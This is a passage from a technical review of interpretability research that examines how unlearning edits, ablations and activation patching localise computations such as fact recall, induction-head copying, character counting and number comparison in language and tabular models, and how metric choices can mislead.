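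Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods and an oracle, OracleGrad, which may change only the weights that hold the details to be forgotten. Precision here is the ROC-AUC for telling planted weights from the rest by a score for relevant change, so 0.5 is chance. They computed the score in several ways and gave each method its best result. These are the figures for email addresses in the smaller model:

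| Method | Weights it changes | Precision | Tokens of the forgotten addresses still predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | output matrices of MLP layers 4 to 8, a range based on causal tracing | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | modules where gradients for the two sets of data diverge | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | no restriction | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | the planted weights | 0.915 | 1.6% |

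In the larger model, MemFlex reduced the last figure to 1.6 per cent, the same as OracleGrad, while its precision stayed at 0.500. A method can therefore suppress a fact completely without concentrating its changes on the weights that store it.

The precision scores are a harsher test of localisation than they appear to be. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every layer contains roughly the same share of them, and a method that chooses layers or modules can't do better than chance, however well it chooses. AlphaEdit could hardly have singled out scattered weights even within the right layer, because it builds on ROME, which changes a whole matrix in one coordinated pattern. Planting each group's details in a few layers would have given these methods a fairer test. The scores do show how little these methods concentrate on individual planted weights.

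Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the details could resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on details of other people, prompted it 200 times about each forgotten person, and counted the forgotten people whose details leaked. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forgotten set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. For the numerical details, SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant to leaking.

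They read the email result as evidence that precise targeting makes erasure last. That may well be true, but OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO and changes far fewer weights. The comparison doesn't include OracleGrad's objective applied to the same number of randomly chosen weights. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control, but didn't test for resurfacing.

### Layers that look a fact up

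*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for choosing sites carefully. It argues that rankings by effect on the output select the wrong part of the recall process, and that a ranking that targets an earlier step does much better.

In their account of recall, which resembles Meng and colleagues', early MLP layers look up an athlete's sport at the position of the athlete's name, and later heads and MLP layers extract it and turn it into the next word. Suppose layers 3 to 7 each supply part of "basketball" and layer 25 writes the word to the output. Layer 25 may have the largest effect on the answer, so causal tracing or attribution patching could rank it first. Training layer 25 stops the model from finishing the sentence correctly, but "basketball" is still in the residual stream, and a multiple-choice question might elicit it by another path through the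 model.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for sports by training probes after each layer and finding the range where probe accuracy rose fastest, which was layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B. For more varied facts, they first used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly, then measured which MLP layers affected the answer through those components. The second method still ranks layers by causal effect, but it counts only the effect that passes through those components instead of each layer's total effect on the output.

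They trained models to forget that basketball players play basketball, updating the same number of parameters in the lookup layers, the output-ranked sites and the random selection. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts, so lower is better:

| Parameters updated | Original sentence format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 |
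| Lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 |

After edits to sites chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it 77 per cent of the time in multiple choice. Training the lookup layers removed the right answer from both formats. When the task was to give individual athletes a new sport, training the lookup layers beat training any other set of sites by more than 40 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about the new sport. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits to sites chosen by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers.

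The locations of the sites support the explanation. In one comparison on varied facts, the sites from attribution patching included 60 per cent of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing was more even, with 30 per cent for the extraction MLPs and 36 per cent for the lookup MLPs, and in Gemma-2-9B it highlighted some lookup layers.

The evidence that output-based rankings selected poor components is stronger than the evidence that the lookup layers are uniquely good. Updating the whole model worked nearly as well as updating the lookup layers in multiple choice, and updating either the whole model or random selections was competitive in the retraining test. Updating the random components in the table caused hardly any unlearning even in the original format, so they are a weak comparison. In the editing experiments, Guo and colleagues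 tuned the learning rate for causal tracing, for the lookup layers and for the whole model, but reused the causal tracing rate for random components.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports targeting the stored knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues identified MLP parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods mostly suppressed the concepts while the model ran and barely changed these vectors. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover through adversarial prompts.

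### Where storage and the best edit differ

Later work tested whether the parameters that store a fact are also the best place to remove it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts through known sets of parameters and built a score that identified the right set almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.981). But unlearning in the set that stored the fact worked better for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. Using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

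They therefore score each group of parameters by what the planned update would do there:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (predicted unspecific change + ε).

Damage counts only if it is positive, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score depends on both the model and the unlearning objective. When Qian and colleagues selected sets of equal size for NPO and SimNPO on data derived from TOFU, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. The best sites for unlearning a fact can therefore differ between methods even when the fact's location does not change.

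In LACUNA's models, the full method, which can also revise the selection during training, beat the baselines tested under both objectives. Under a third objective, several methods with a fixed selection still did better. The score is only a first-order estimate of an update's effect, so it can fail for the same reasons as attribution patching.

How much an edit damages other knowledge also depends on what else shares the site. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text but separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They then compared the models at the same level of forgetting. With two unlearning methods, removing biology did about four times less damage to other knowledge in the most separated models than in the least separated one. With a third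 method, it did 1.3 times less. The training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models, but the result suggests why knowing an exact location might not help much if the knowledge to be kept depends on the same parameters.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison with other sites has to include enough of them. In Alpaca-7B, 5 of 24 random heads worked. Someone who compared a chosen head with a single random head would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing the random one fail, and might have concluded that the chosen head was special. With ten random heads, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 10 per cent.

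Some of the comparison sites should come from the same layers as the chosen ones. The lookup layers for sports are early in the model, so an edit there can affect the input to every later layer. Comparing against random MLP layers from any depth can't show whether the benefit comes from editing the lookup or from editing early in the model. Comparing neurons linked to the lookup with other neurons in the same layers would help separate these explanations, for ablations as well as edits.

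Each site also needs an equally good edit. One way to do this is to give every site the same objective, training data and number of trainable parameters, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compare the results at the same level of forgetting. Qian and colleagues fix most of these conditions when they define the value of a site. Adding a vector of the same length everywhere doesn't make the edits equally good, because a length that suits one head may be too large or too small for another.

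Planted knowledge lets researchers distinguish a bad ranking from a good one that doesn't help with editing. Much of the testing needed to do this is already possible with LACUNA's models. The six masks cover 30 per cent of the eligible weights, which leaves plenty for random control masks with the same number of weights in each layer. Applying OracleGrad's objective to the planted weights and to these controls, then running the resurfacing test, would show whether the erasure lasts because it targets the right weights.

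## Copying from context: a few heads in some models, many in others

The tests on truthfulness and planted facts fixed in advance how many parts to change, such as 16 heads or 10 per cent of the value vectors. But researchers have to measure how many parts a computation uses, and the number can differ a lot between models doing the same task. Copying text from earlier in the prompt is a good example.

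### How an induction head copies

If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, B is a good guess for the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the guess would be "sat". Induction heads, which are also part of the John and Mary circuit, make this prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier A, and its output raises that token's logit. Random tokens make this a clean test because patterns learned in training can't help the model predict the next one.

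The mechanism normally takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at first. A previous token head in an earlier layer therefore records at B that A came just before it. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies B.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small attention-only models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction from having more context. But they warned that if two heads do something similar, removing them one at a time can hide the importance of both.

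### Removing one head or keeping one

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show that removing heads one at a time can be badly misleading. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads in its second layer and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the pictures. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the earlier picture and copy its label. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent accuracy, and the trained model reached 99.99 per cent.

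They then tested the second-layer heads in two ways. In the first, they switched off one head at a time and left the other seven on. Switching off Head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy only to about 98 per cent, and switching off any other head hardly changed it. This test alone would suggest that Head 3 contributes a little and the others almost nothing.

In the second test, they switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone also reached about 98 per cent, and other heads did well by themselves too. The more strongly a head attended to the right label, the better it tended to do alone.

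A head's Shapley value averages its effect over every order in which the heads can be removed. With two heads, there are only two orders, and these tests measure the head's effect in both, so the scores differ by exactly the interaction between the heads. With eight heads, the tests measure the head's effect only when it is removed first or last, and leave out the six positions in between.

Keeping only one head has the opposite weakness, since it misses heads that work only with others. Singh and colleagues avoided much of this problem by leaving the first layer running, because three previous-token heads in that layer supply the information that the induction heads use to find a match. If they had kept only one head in the whole network, no induction head could have found its match, and all eight would have looked useless.

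The heads' effects on accuracy are not additive. Head 3 alone raises accuracy 48 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the other seven together also raise it 48 points, but all eight together raise it only 50. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, which may be true of the heads' outputs.

One head was also enough to learn the task. When the network was retrained with only one second-layer head switched on throughout, it still reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, whichever head was used, but it learned somewhat more slowly. The extra heads may therefore exist because they speed up learning. Like Chinchilla, the model developed this redundancy without dropout.

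### Finding groups of heads from the weights

A large model has far too many groups of heads to try them all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, chooses the groups from the weights alone, before testing any behaviour:

1. For every pair of heads in different layers, measure how closely the directions the earlier head writes match those the later head reads. Do this separately for the later head's queries, keys and values.
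2. Link two heads if the match is unusually close for pairs of that kind and that distance apart.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities, which have more links within them than chance would produce.

The measure of closeness is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖).

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, R is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each head used only one direction, C would be the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two directions, and a value of 0 would mean that the later head can't read the earlier one's output directly.

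In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links passed the test, and the clustering produced five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the model's five strongest induction heads. "Strongest" here means that they attend most to the token they should copy, not that ablating them has the largest effect.

To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The copying gain is the average prediction loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, these were 12.61 and 0.21, for a gain of 12.40. Wang then applied mean ablation to groups of heads. The table shows the percentage of the copying gain that each ablation removed:

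| Model | Heads in community | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
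| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Values above 100 mean the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. The GPT-Neo result is not useful evidence, because removing random heads did nearly as much damage, and Wang reports it only as a caveat.

Removing the five strongest induction heads has a large effect in GPT-2 small but little effect in GPT-2 medium when the other heads are intact. If the rest of the community is removed first, removing those five heads from GPT-2 medium causes a further loss of 18.0 points instead of 4.7. So these heads can copy, but other heads compensate when they are removed.

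A fixed top five may also include most of the induction heads in one model and only a minority in another. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but four in models with a built-in copying mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) instead ablated all the induction heads at once. On made-up token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of random heads had little effect.

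Models differ in the same way on other tasks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that make models answer from prior knowledge when an image contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 such heads together changed some answers. For 85.5 per cent of those answers, removing just one of the heads would not have been enough. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

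### When the parts don't sum to the whole

In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of parts of the same 30-head community can sum to more or less than the effect of the whole community, depending on how we divide it. The whole community has an effect of 94.7 per cent. If we divide it into the five induction heads and the other 25 heads, the two effects sum to 133.7 per cent. Wang also split the 25 into previous token head 4.11, which removes 1.9 per cent alone, and the remaining 24, which remove 13.5 per cent. With this three-part division, the effects sum to only 76.2 per cent.

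The low sum comes from redundancy. Head 4.11 and the other 24 heads have separate effects of 1.9 and 13.5, which add up to 15.4, but removing them all together has an effect of 72.9. Perhaps some of the 24 can also record which token came before, so the induction heads can still find their matches as long as any of these records remain. Redundancy also explains the low sum for the name movers and their backups.

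The high sum would then come from dependence. Without the records, the five induction heads have nothing to match, so removing the other 25 also wipes out much of what those five do. Removing the five afterwards costs only 21.8 points more, not 60.8. Adding the separate effects counts the same lost copying twice. The two interactions account for the full difference:

76.2 + 57.5 − 39.0 = 94.7.

A limit on the possible damage can also push the sum above the whole, even if neither part depends on the other. Suppose two groups of heads each add 5 units to a copying signal, and neither affects the other. The result depends on how the copying gain responds to the total:

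| Copying gain | Loss from removing one group | Loss from removing both | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises from zero at 4 units to its maximum at 10 | 83% | 100% | 167% |
| rises from zero at 0 units to its maximum at 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The groups are identical in both rows, but the first row looks like dependence and the second like backup. A researcher could test whether either is real by checking whether the induction heads still attend to the right token without the rest of the community.

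In Pythia-2.8B, the high sum must be at least partly due to a limit on how much of the copying gain can be lost. Four of the five strongest induction heads belong to the community, and removing those four alone eliminates 35.7 per cent of the gain. Removing the rest of the community eliminates 96.9 per cent, so almost none is left to lose when the four heads are removed too.

### Testing a community of 443 heads

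The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 heads, or 43 per cent of the model's total. Wang's size-matched control is good evidence that removing this many heads does not necessarily disrupt copying much. Wang removed random sets of 443 heads from the 581 outside the community, and copying fell by a median of only 2.9 per cent. Each set contained about three-quarters of these heads, so the result also shows that the community and the remaining quarter of the outside heads can do nearly all the copying.

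However, this control doesn't match the community's depth in the network. In 17 layers, the community contains more than half of the heads, so a layer-matched control has to include some of them. Wang's layer-matched control took 222 of its 443 heads from the community, and removing all 443 eliminated 90.5 per cent of the copying gain.

Half of the set came from the community, so the 90.5 per cent doesn't show that any large set from the same layers stops copying. It can't show that the community is special within those layers either. The result suggests that removing about half of the community's heads would be enough to stop most copying, provided the 221 outside heads contributed little to the loss.

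Neither control shows that all 443 heads take part in copying. A few dozen might do the copying while the rest belong to the community for other reasons. Removing random halves, quarters and eighths of the community would show how quickly the effect shrinks. The evidence is clearer in GPT-2 small and medium, where removing random heads from the same layers reduced copying by no more than 2.9 per cent.

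The contribution of neurons that feed the induction heads is spread even more thinly. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how closely their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 reduced the copying gain by 0.6 per cent, the top 300 by 3.4 per cent, and the top 1,000 by 19.5 per cent. Removing matched random neurons reduced it by 0.1 per cent. If the effects were additive and the ranking were right, removing the top 1,000 could reduce the gain by at most ten times as much as removing the top 100, or 6 per cent. Ablating any one of these neurons would probably have no detectable effect.

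### How many heads a function vector needs

Copying isn't enough for every task with examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the model has to work out that it should give opposites, because "big" has no earlier answer to copy. Todd and colleagues proposed in 2024 that certain heads carry a signal for the task, and that adding up their average outputs gives a function vector. The method has four steps:

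1. Average each head's output over prompts with correct examples of the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, insert one head's average output, and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
3. Rank the heads by this effect and add up the average outputs of the top n.
4. Add the sum to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples, and check whether the model now does the task.

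Todd and colleagues found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tried the method on 36 models and 11 tasks, using between 2 and 1,024 heads. A small number of heads worked best for translating into English, recalling facts and changing the form of a word. Translating from English worked poorly with up to 32 heads and better with 64 or 128. Some factual tasks were exceptions. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, for example, the vector for naming a country's capital had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

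These numbers measure how many head outputs it takes to trigger a task from outside, and the model may normally use a different number of heads. Step 2 ranks heads by testing them one at a time, so heads that work only together may rank low and be added to the vector late. The method also adds the whole vector at one layer, although the heads normally write at several. Even with the best settings for each model and task, the vector reached 90 per cent of five-example accuracy in only 52 per cent of cases.

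Later studies often choose the number of heads based on the model's size. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used 16 heads in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 80 in the 27-billion-parameter version. The results for translation suggest that the task matters too.

Function vector heads also affect how we should read ablations of induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind barely overlapped, but function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90 per cent of all heads. Ablating further down the induction ranking will therefore remove function vector heads as well.

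In models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads. Accuracy on prompts with examples fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, so induction heads can't fully replace function vector heads on these tasks. The small drop from removing induction heads doesn't rule out a contribution from them, because the heads most likely to compensate for their removal were still running.

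The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of induction heads and function vector heads. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in models with newer designs. In those models, the damage from removing induction heads grew with a token's position in the text, while the damage from removing function vector heads largely levelled off.

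## Counting and comparing numbers: parts that work only together

An induction head can copy a token by itself, even if the model normally uses several. In some other computations, the result appears only when the outputs of several heads add up in the residual stream. Testing heads one at a time can then produce a ranking in which no head stands out, or one that changes with the choice of prompts.

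### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, and the width isn't given in the prompt. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

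They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged an early layer's residual stream for each character count. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. Zeroing the curve's main dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

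A curve is a better way to store 150 counts than a straight line, because the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart. On a line, keeping the minimum spacing between neighbouring points would make the vectors for high counts very long, and layer normalisation would then shrink them.

However, each of the main counting heads in the first layer writes along an almost straight line. It attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. At four characters per token, its attention to the newline changes mainly between about 16 and 48 characters after it. The head also adjusts its output for the length of the tokens it attends to.

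Each head's output is almost straight because the head computes a weighted average of value vectors. Shifting attention from the newline to ordinary tokens moves the output along the line between their values, so the head can't add curvature that its inputs lack. Several heads that shift attention at different points can produce a curve together, because their sum changes direction. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

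This argument leaves out the MLP layers, which could bend a straight line. The 2026 version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* justifies the omission by reporting that attention affects the count representation four times as much as the MLP layers do.

Later heads compare the count with the line width, and each attends most to the previous newline when a particular number of characters is left on the line. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. A second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters left, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes the whole range.

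### Two outputs that have to be added

An invented example with two heads and three cases shows how this affects a ranking:

| Characters left | Head A writes | Head B writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 17 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Head A writes the same vector for 5 and 17, and head B writes the same vector for 5 and 11. Neither head alone distinguishes all three numbers, but the sum of their outputs is different for each.

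Suppose the next word needs 10 characters, so the model should break the line only when 5 characters are left. It can compute a newline score by subtracting the second coordinate of the sum from the first, which gives 1 for 5 characters and 0 otherwise. If a researcher noises the heads with activations from the 11-character prompt, A accounts for the whole effect, because B's output is the same on both prompts. The whole effect comes from B when the activations are from the 17-character prompt. Averaging over the two pairs makes the heads look equally important. The effects add exactly in both cases, so a researcher who tested for interactions would not discover that the model needs both heads.

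Suppose a neuron detects 17 characters. It adds the two coordinates, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If we start from the 11-character prompt and restore only A or only B from the 17-character prompt, the neuron stays at 0. Restoring both raises it to 1, as in the AND case from the first section.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated directions in the residual stream and did not rank single heads, so nobody has shown how flat such a ranking would be in Haiku. They first tried patching and probing without a map of the model's features, and made little progress. They blame this on probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, so their lack of progress isn't evidence that single-head patching fails.

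The researchers also disturbed several heads at once by changing the prompt. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in code comparisons, drew some heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction. Across 180 character pairs, those that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to affect the prediction more.

### Comparing two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that comparing two numbers also depends on a sum. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a solved example followed by a prompt such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". In the corrupted prompt, they replaced the larger number with a small one, here 12, so the right answer became 61.

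When they copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, a successful patch made the model answer 12 instead of 99. The patch restored the information that the first number is larger, and the model then copied whatever number was in that position. They therefore counted a patch as successful if the model's next token was the first digit of 12. A patch that only carried over the clean answer would fail this test.

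By their account, the model represents the size of each number along a separate direction. Head 14 in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's position and writes it along a direction v₁. The residual stream at that position already has the second number's size along v₂. Neurons in the MLP layers of layers 14 and 15 then read the sum of these two vectors and compute which number is larger. The representations of the numbers also lie on a curve, as those of the character counts do, but the model seems to use only these straight directions for the comparison.

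The table shows how often restoring each site at the second number's position changed the answer as intended:

| Restored from the clean run | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ in head 14's output | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| v₂ in the stream before layer 14 | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Both | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The v₁–v₂ plane after attention in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole stream after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

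As in the invented example, which part scores higher depends on which input differs between the prompts. A study that changed only the second number would give head 14 a score of zero, although every comparison requires the first number's size.

### Restoring a head together with its background

Hindupur and colleagues report that writing a single head's output into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. To find the heads that mattered, they restored each layer-14 head together with the layer-13 residual stream at the same position. They restored the whole stream for comparisons of three numbers, but only its v₂ direction for comparisons of two.

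This joint patch measures what the head does when the information it has to combine with is present. It needs a baseline in which the researcher restores the background alone:

head's added effect = E − E.

Suppose restoring the background alone recovers 0.6 of the effect, and restoring the background and the head together recovers 0.7. The head adds only 0.1. Without subtracting the background-only result, even a head that did nothing would appear to recover 0.6.

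The added effect equals E(head) + I by the definition of an interaction. Using it as the head's effect therefore attributes the whole interaction to the head, even though the background is just as necessary. Separating the two terms requires a third measurement, of the head alone. Hindupur and colleagues show the baseline throughout and the heads alone for two numbers.

For two numbers, restoring v₁ alone in head 14 changed 46 per cent of answers, so "almost no effect" seems too strong, at least for that head. Adding v₂ raised this to 67.5 per cent, although v₂ alone changed none, which is an interaction of 21.5 percentage points. However, each answer counts as either changed or unchanged, so v₂ alone may have shifted the logits, but not far enough to change an answer.

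A background can also restore so much of the answer that a head's effect doesn't show. When the second number differed, restoring the whole layer-13 stream already produced the expected first digit in 98 per cent of cases, so adding any head could improve the result by almost nothing. Restoring only v₂ left more room for improvement.

Restoring more of the stream doesn't always recover more of the behaviour. At the first number's position, restoring one direction after layer 13 changed 94 per cent of answers, but restoring the entire stream changed only 7 per cent. Hindupur and colleagues had trained this direction to change the answer, so it may exploit a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. The rest of the stream may also counteract the change. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that training can find such pathways, but take partial reassurance from the heads and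 neurons they identified.

The measured effect also depends on the scoring rule. Restoring the whole layer-13 stream at the second number's position scored 98 per cent on the first digit but only 11.5 per cent on the whole number. In one case, the clean prompt contained 55 and 70, the corrupted prompt contained 55 and 33, and the patched model answered 30, taking the last digit from 70. Restoring v₂ alone scored about 79 per cent on both measures. Most of the researchers' evidence shows that changing these directions is enough to change the answer. They don't claim that the model would fail without them.

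### One test row or 64

A metric can make a localised computation look spread out. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that takes a table of labelled rows and unlabelled test rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. In one task, the label was a × b + c for three features a, b and c.

With one test row, they restored each of 265 positions in turn. The test row's label position recovered 100 per cent of the effect, and each of the others recovered almost nothing. With 64 test rows and 328 positions, no single position recovered much. They conclude that no position has enough causal weight when the signal is averaged over rows, and describe the computation as distributed.

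Averaging could produce this result even if the model handles every row as before. Suppose each row's prediction depends on that row's own position. Restoring one position then repairs one of the 64 predictions. If the corruption changed them all equally, the average recovers by 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

The ratio is also unstable when corruption moves the predictions for different rows in opposite directions. Suppose it raises one row's prediction by 3 and lowers another's by 2.9, so the average changes by only 0.05. Restoring the first row moves the average by 1.5, a "recovery" of 3,000 per cent, and restoring the second gives −2,900 per cent. With 64 rows, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues found no valid recovery ratio at any layer because the gap between the clean and corrupted averages was so small, so their null result is weak evidence about the model.

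The best of the 328 positions was position 324, which is reportedly not the label position. But the sequence gains one position for each test row, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes version 2 as giving every test row its own placeholder label, so position 324 may well be the label position of another test row.

The architecture also makes it unlikely that extra test rows spread the computation out. In the original *TabPFN* (2022), test rows read only from training rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that can process the training rows once and reuse the result for new test rows. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) says that TabPFN-2.5 keeps that version's cell-by-cell design. If TabPFN-2.5 also keeps test rows separate, one row's prediction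 can't depend on how many other test rows there are, and most of the contrast between 1 and 64 rows would come from the metric. To check this, researchers could restore each row's label position and measure only that row's prediction.

In another task, the label was the square of the sum of 50 features. Restoring one block of features at a time recovered almost nothing at any layer, which Gupta, Kumar and colleagues attribute to the need to combine all 50. But a single feature can still have an effect when all of them are needed. If ten features are each 3 too high, the sum is 30 too high and its square is 900 too high on average. Correcting one feature reduces that error to 27², or 729, which is a recovery of 19 per cent. Cancellation may be part of the reason here too. When the researchers replaced 25 features with random values, the average gap was only about −0.05, and the apparent peaks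 changed with the random seed.

### How the size of the unit changes the ranking

A ranking becomes flatter if researchers divide the important unit into enough pieces. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFNv2 on 49 datasets. Making attention across rows uniform in layer 9 lowered accuracy from 87 to 49 per cent, about the same as always guessing the most common class. Layer 9 would therefore rank very high among layers. But the signal is spread over all six of its heads. If they contributed equally and their effects added, each would account for only about 6 of the 38 percentage points.

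Units can also be too large. When Gupta, Kumar and colleagues replaced the full residual stream after any layer with its clean value, recovery was about 100 per cent. The method guarantees this result: every later layer receives exactly what it received in the clean run, so the output has to match. The recovery therefore isn't evidence of a highly distributed representation, although they interpret it that way.

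To control for size, Gurnee and colleagues compared the damage from ablating the character-count dimensions with the damage from ablating the same number of random dimensions. Wang also controlled for size when studying copying.

### Three explanations for a flat ranking

A flat ranking may mean that many components each do part of the work, that they duplicate each other, or that the site or metric is the wrong size. Suppose there are ten components and ten test cases. The percentages below are shares of the full effect, averaged over the cases:

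| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove five | Remove all | Restore one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal shares | 10% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Ten parts, all necessary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ten copies of one signal | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One component for each case | 10% | 50% | 100% | 10% |

All ten components score equally in every row. The term "distributed computation" covers the first two arrangements. If the components contribute equal shares, the damage grows in proportion to the number removed. If all ten are necessary, restoring one has no effect unless the researcher also restores the other nine, so a joint patch tests for this by restoring them together.

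The ten copies are another example of the redundant max(A, B) case. Real copies are usually imperfect, so their separate losses may not be zero, but a joint loss much larger than the sum of those losses is a sign of redundancy.

In the last row, each component does the whole job for one case, and the work looks shared only because the results are averaged. Removing larger groups can't distinguish this from equal shares, because the two rows are identical, but scoring the cases separately can. If each component handles one case, removing it lowers the score on that case by 100 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, whereas removing a component with an equal share lowers the score on every case by 10 per cent.

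If the site may be the wrong size, researchers can test this by repeating the ranking with larger and smaller units, such as layers, heads and directions, and comparing each unit with others of its size. If a peak appears at one of these sizes, the original units had split the important part or mixed it with something else.

These tests need more measurements than most studies report. In TabICLv2, another model for tables, Biloš and colleagues found that removing any one of the 12 blocks that compare rows lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while making attention uniform in all 12 lowered it by 29. This could reflect redundancy or equal contributions from each block, since 12 losses of less than 3 points could add up to 29. The interventions also differ, because removing a block takes out its MLP layer as well. Making attention uniform in one, three and six blocks would give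 results that can be compared with the 12-block result.

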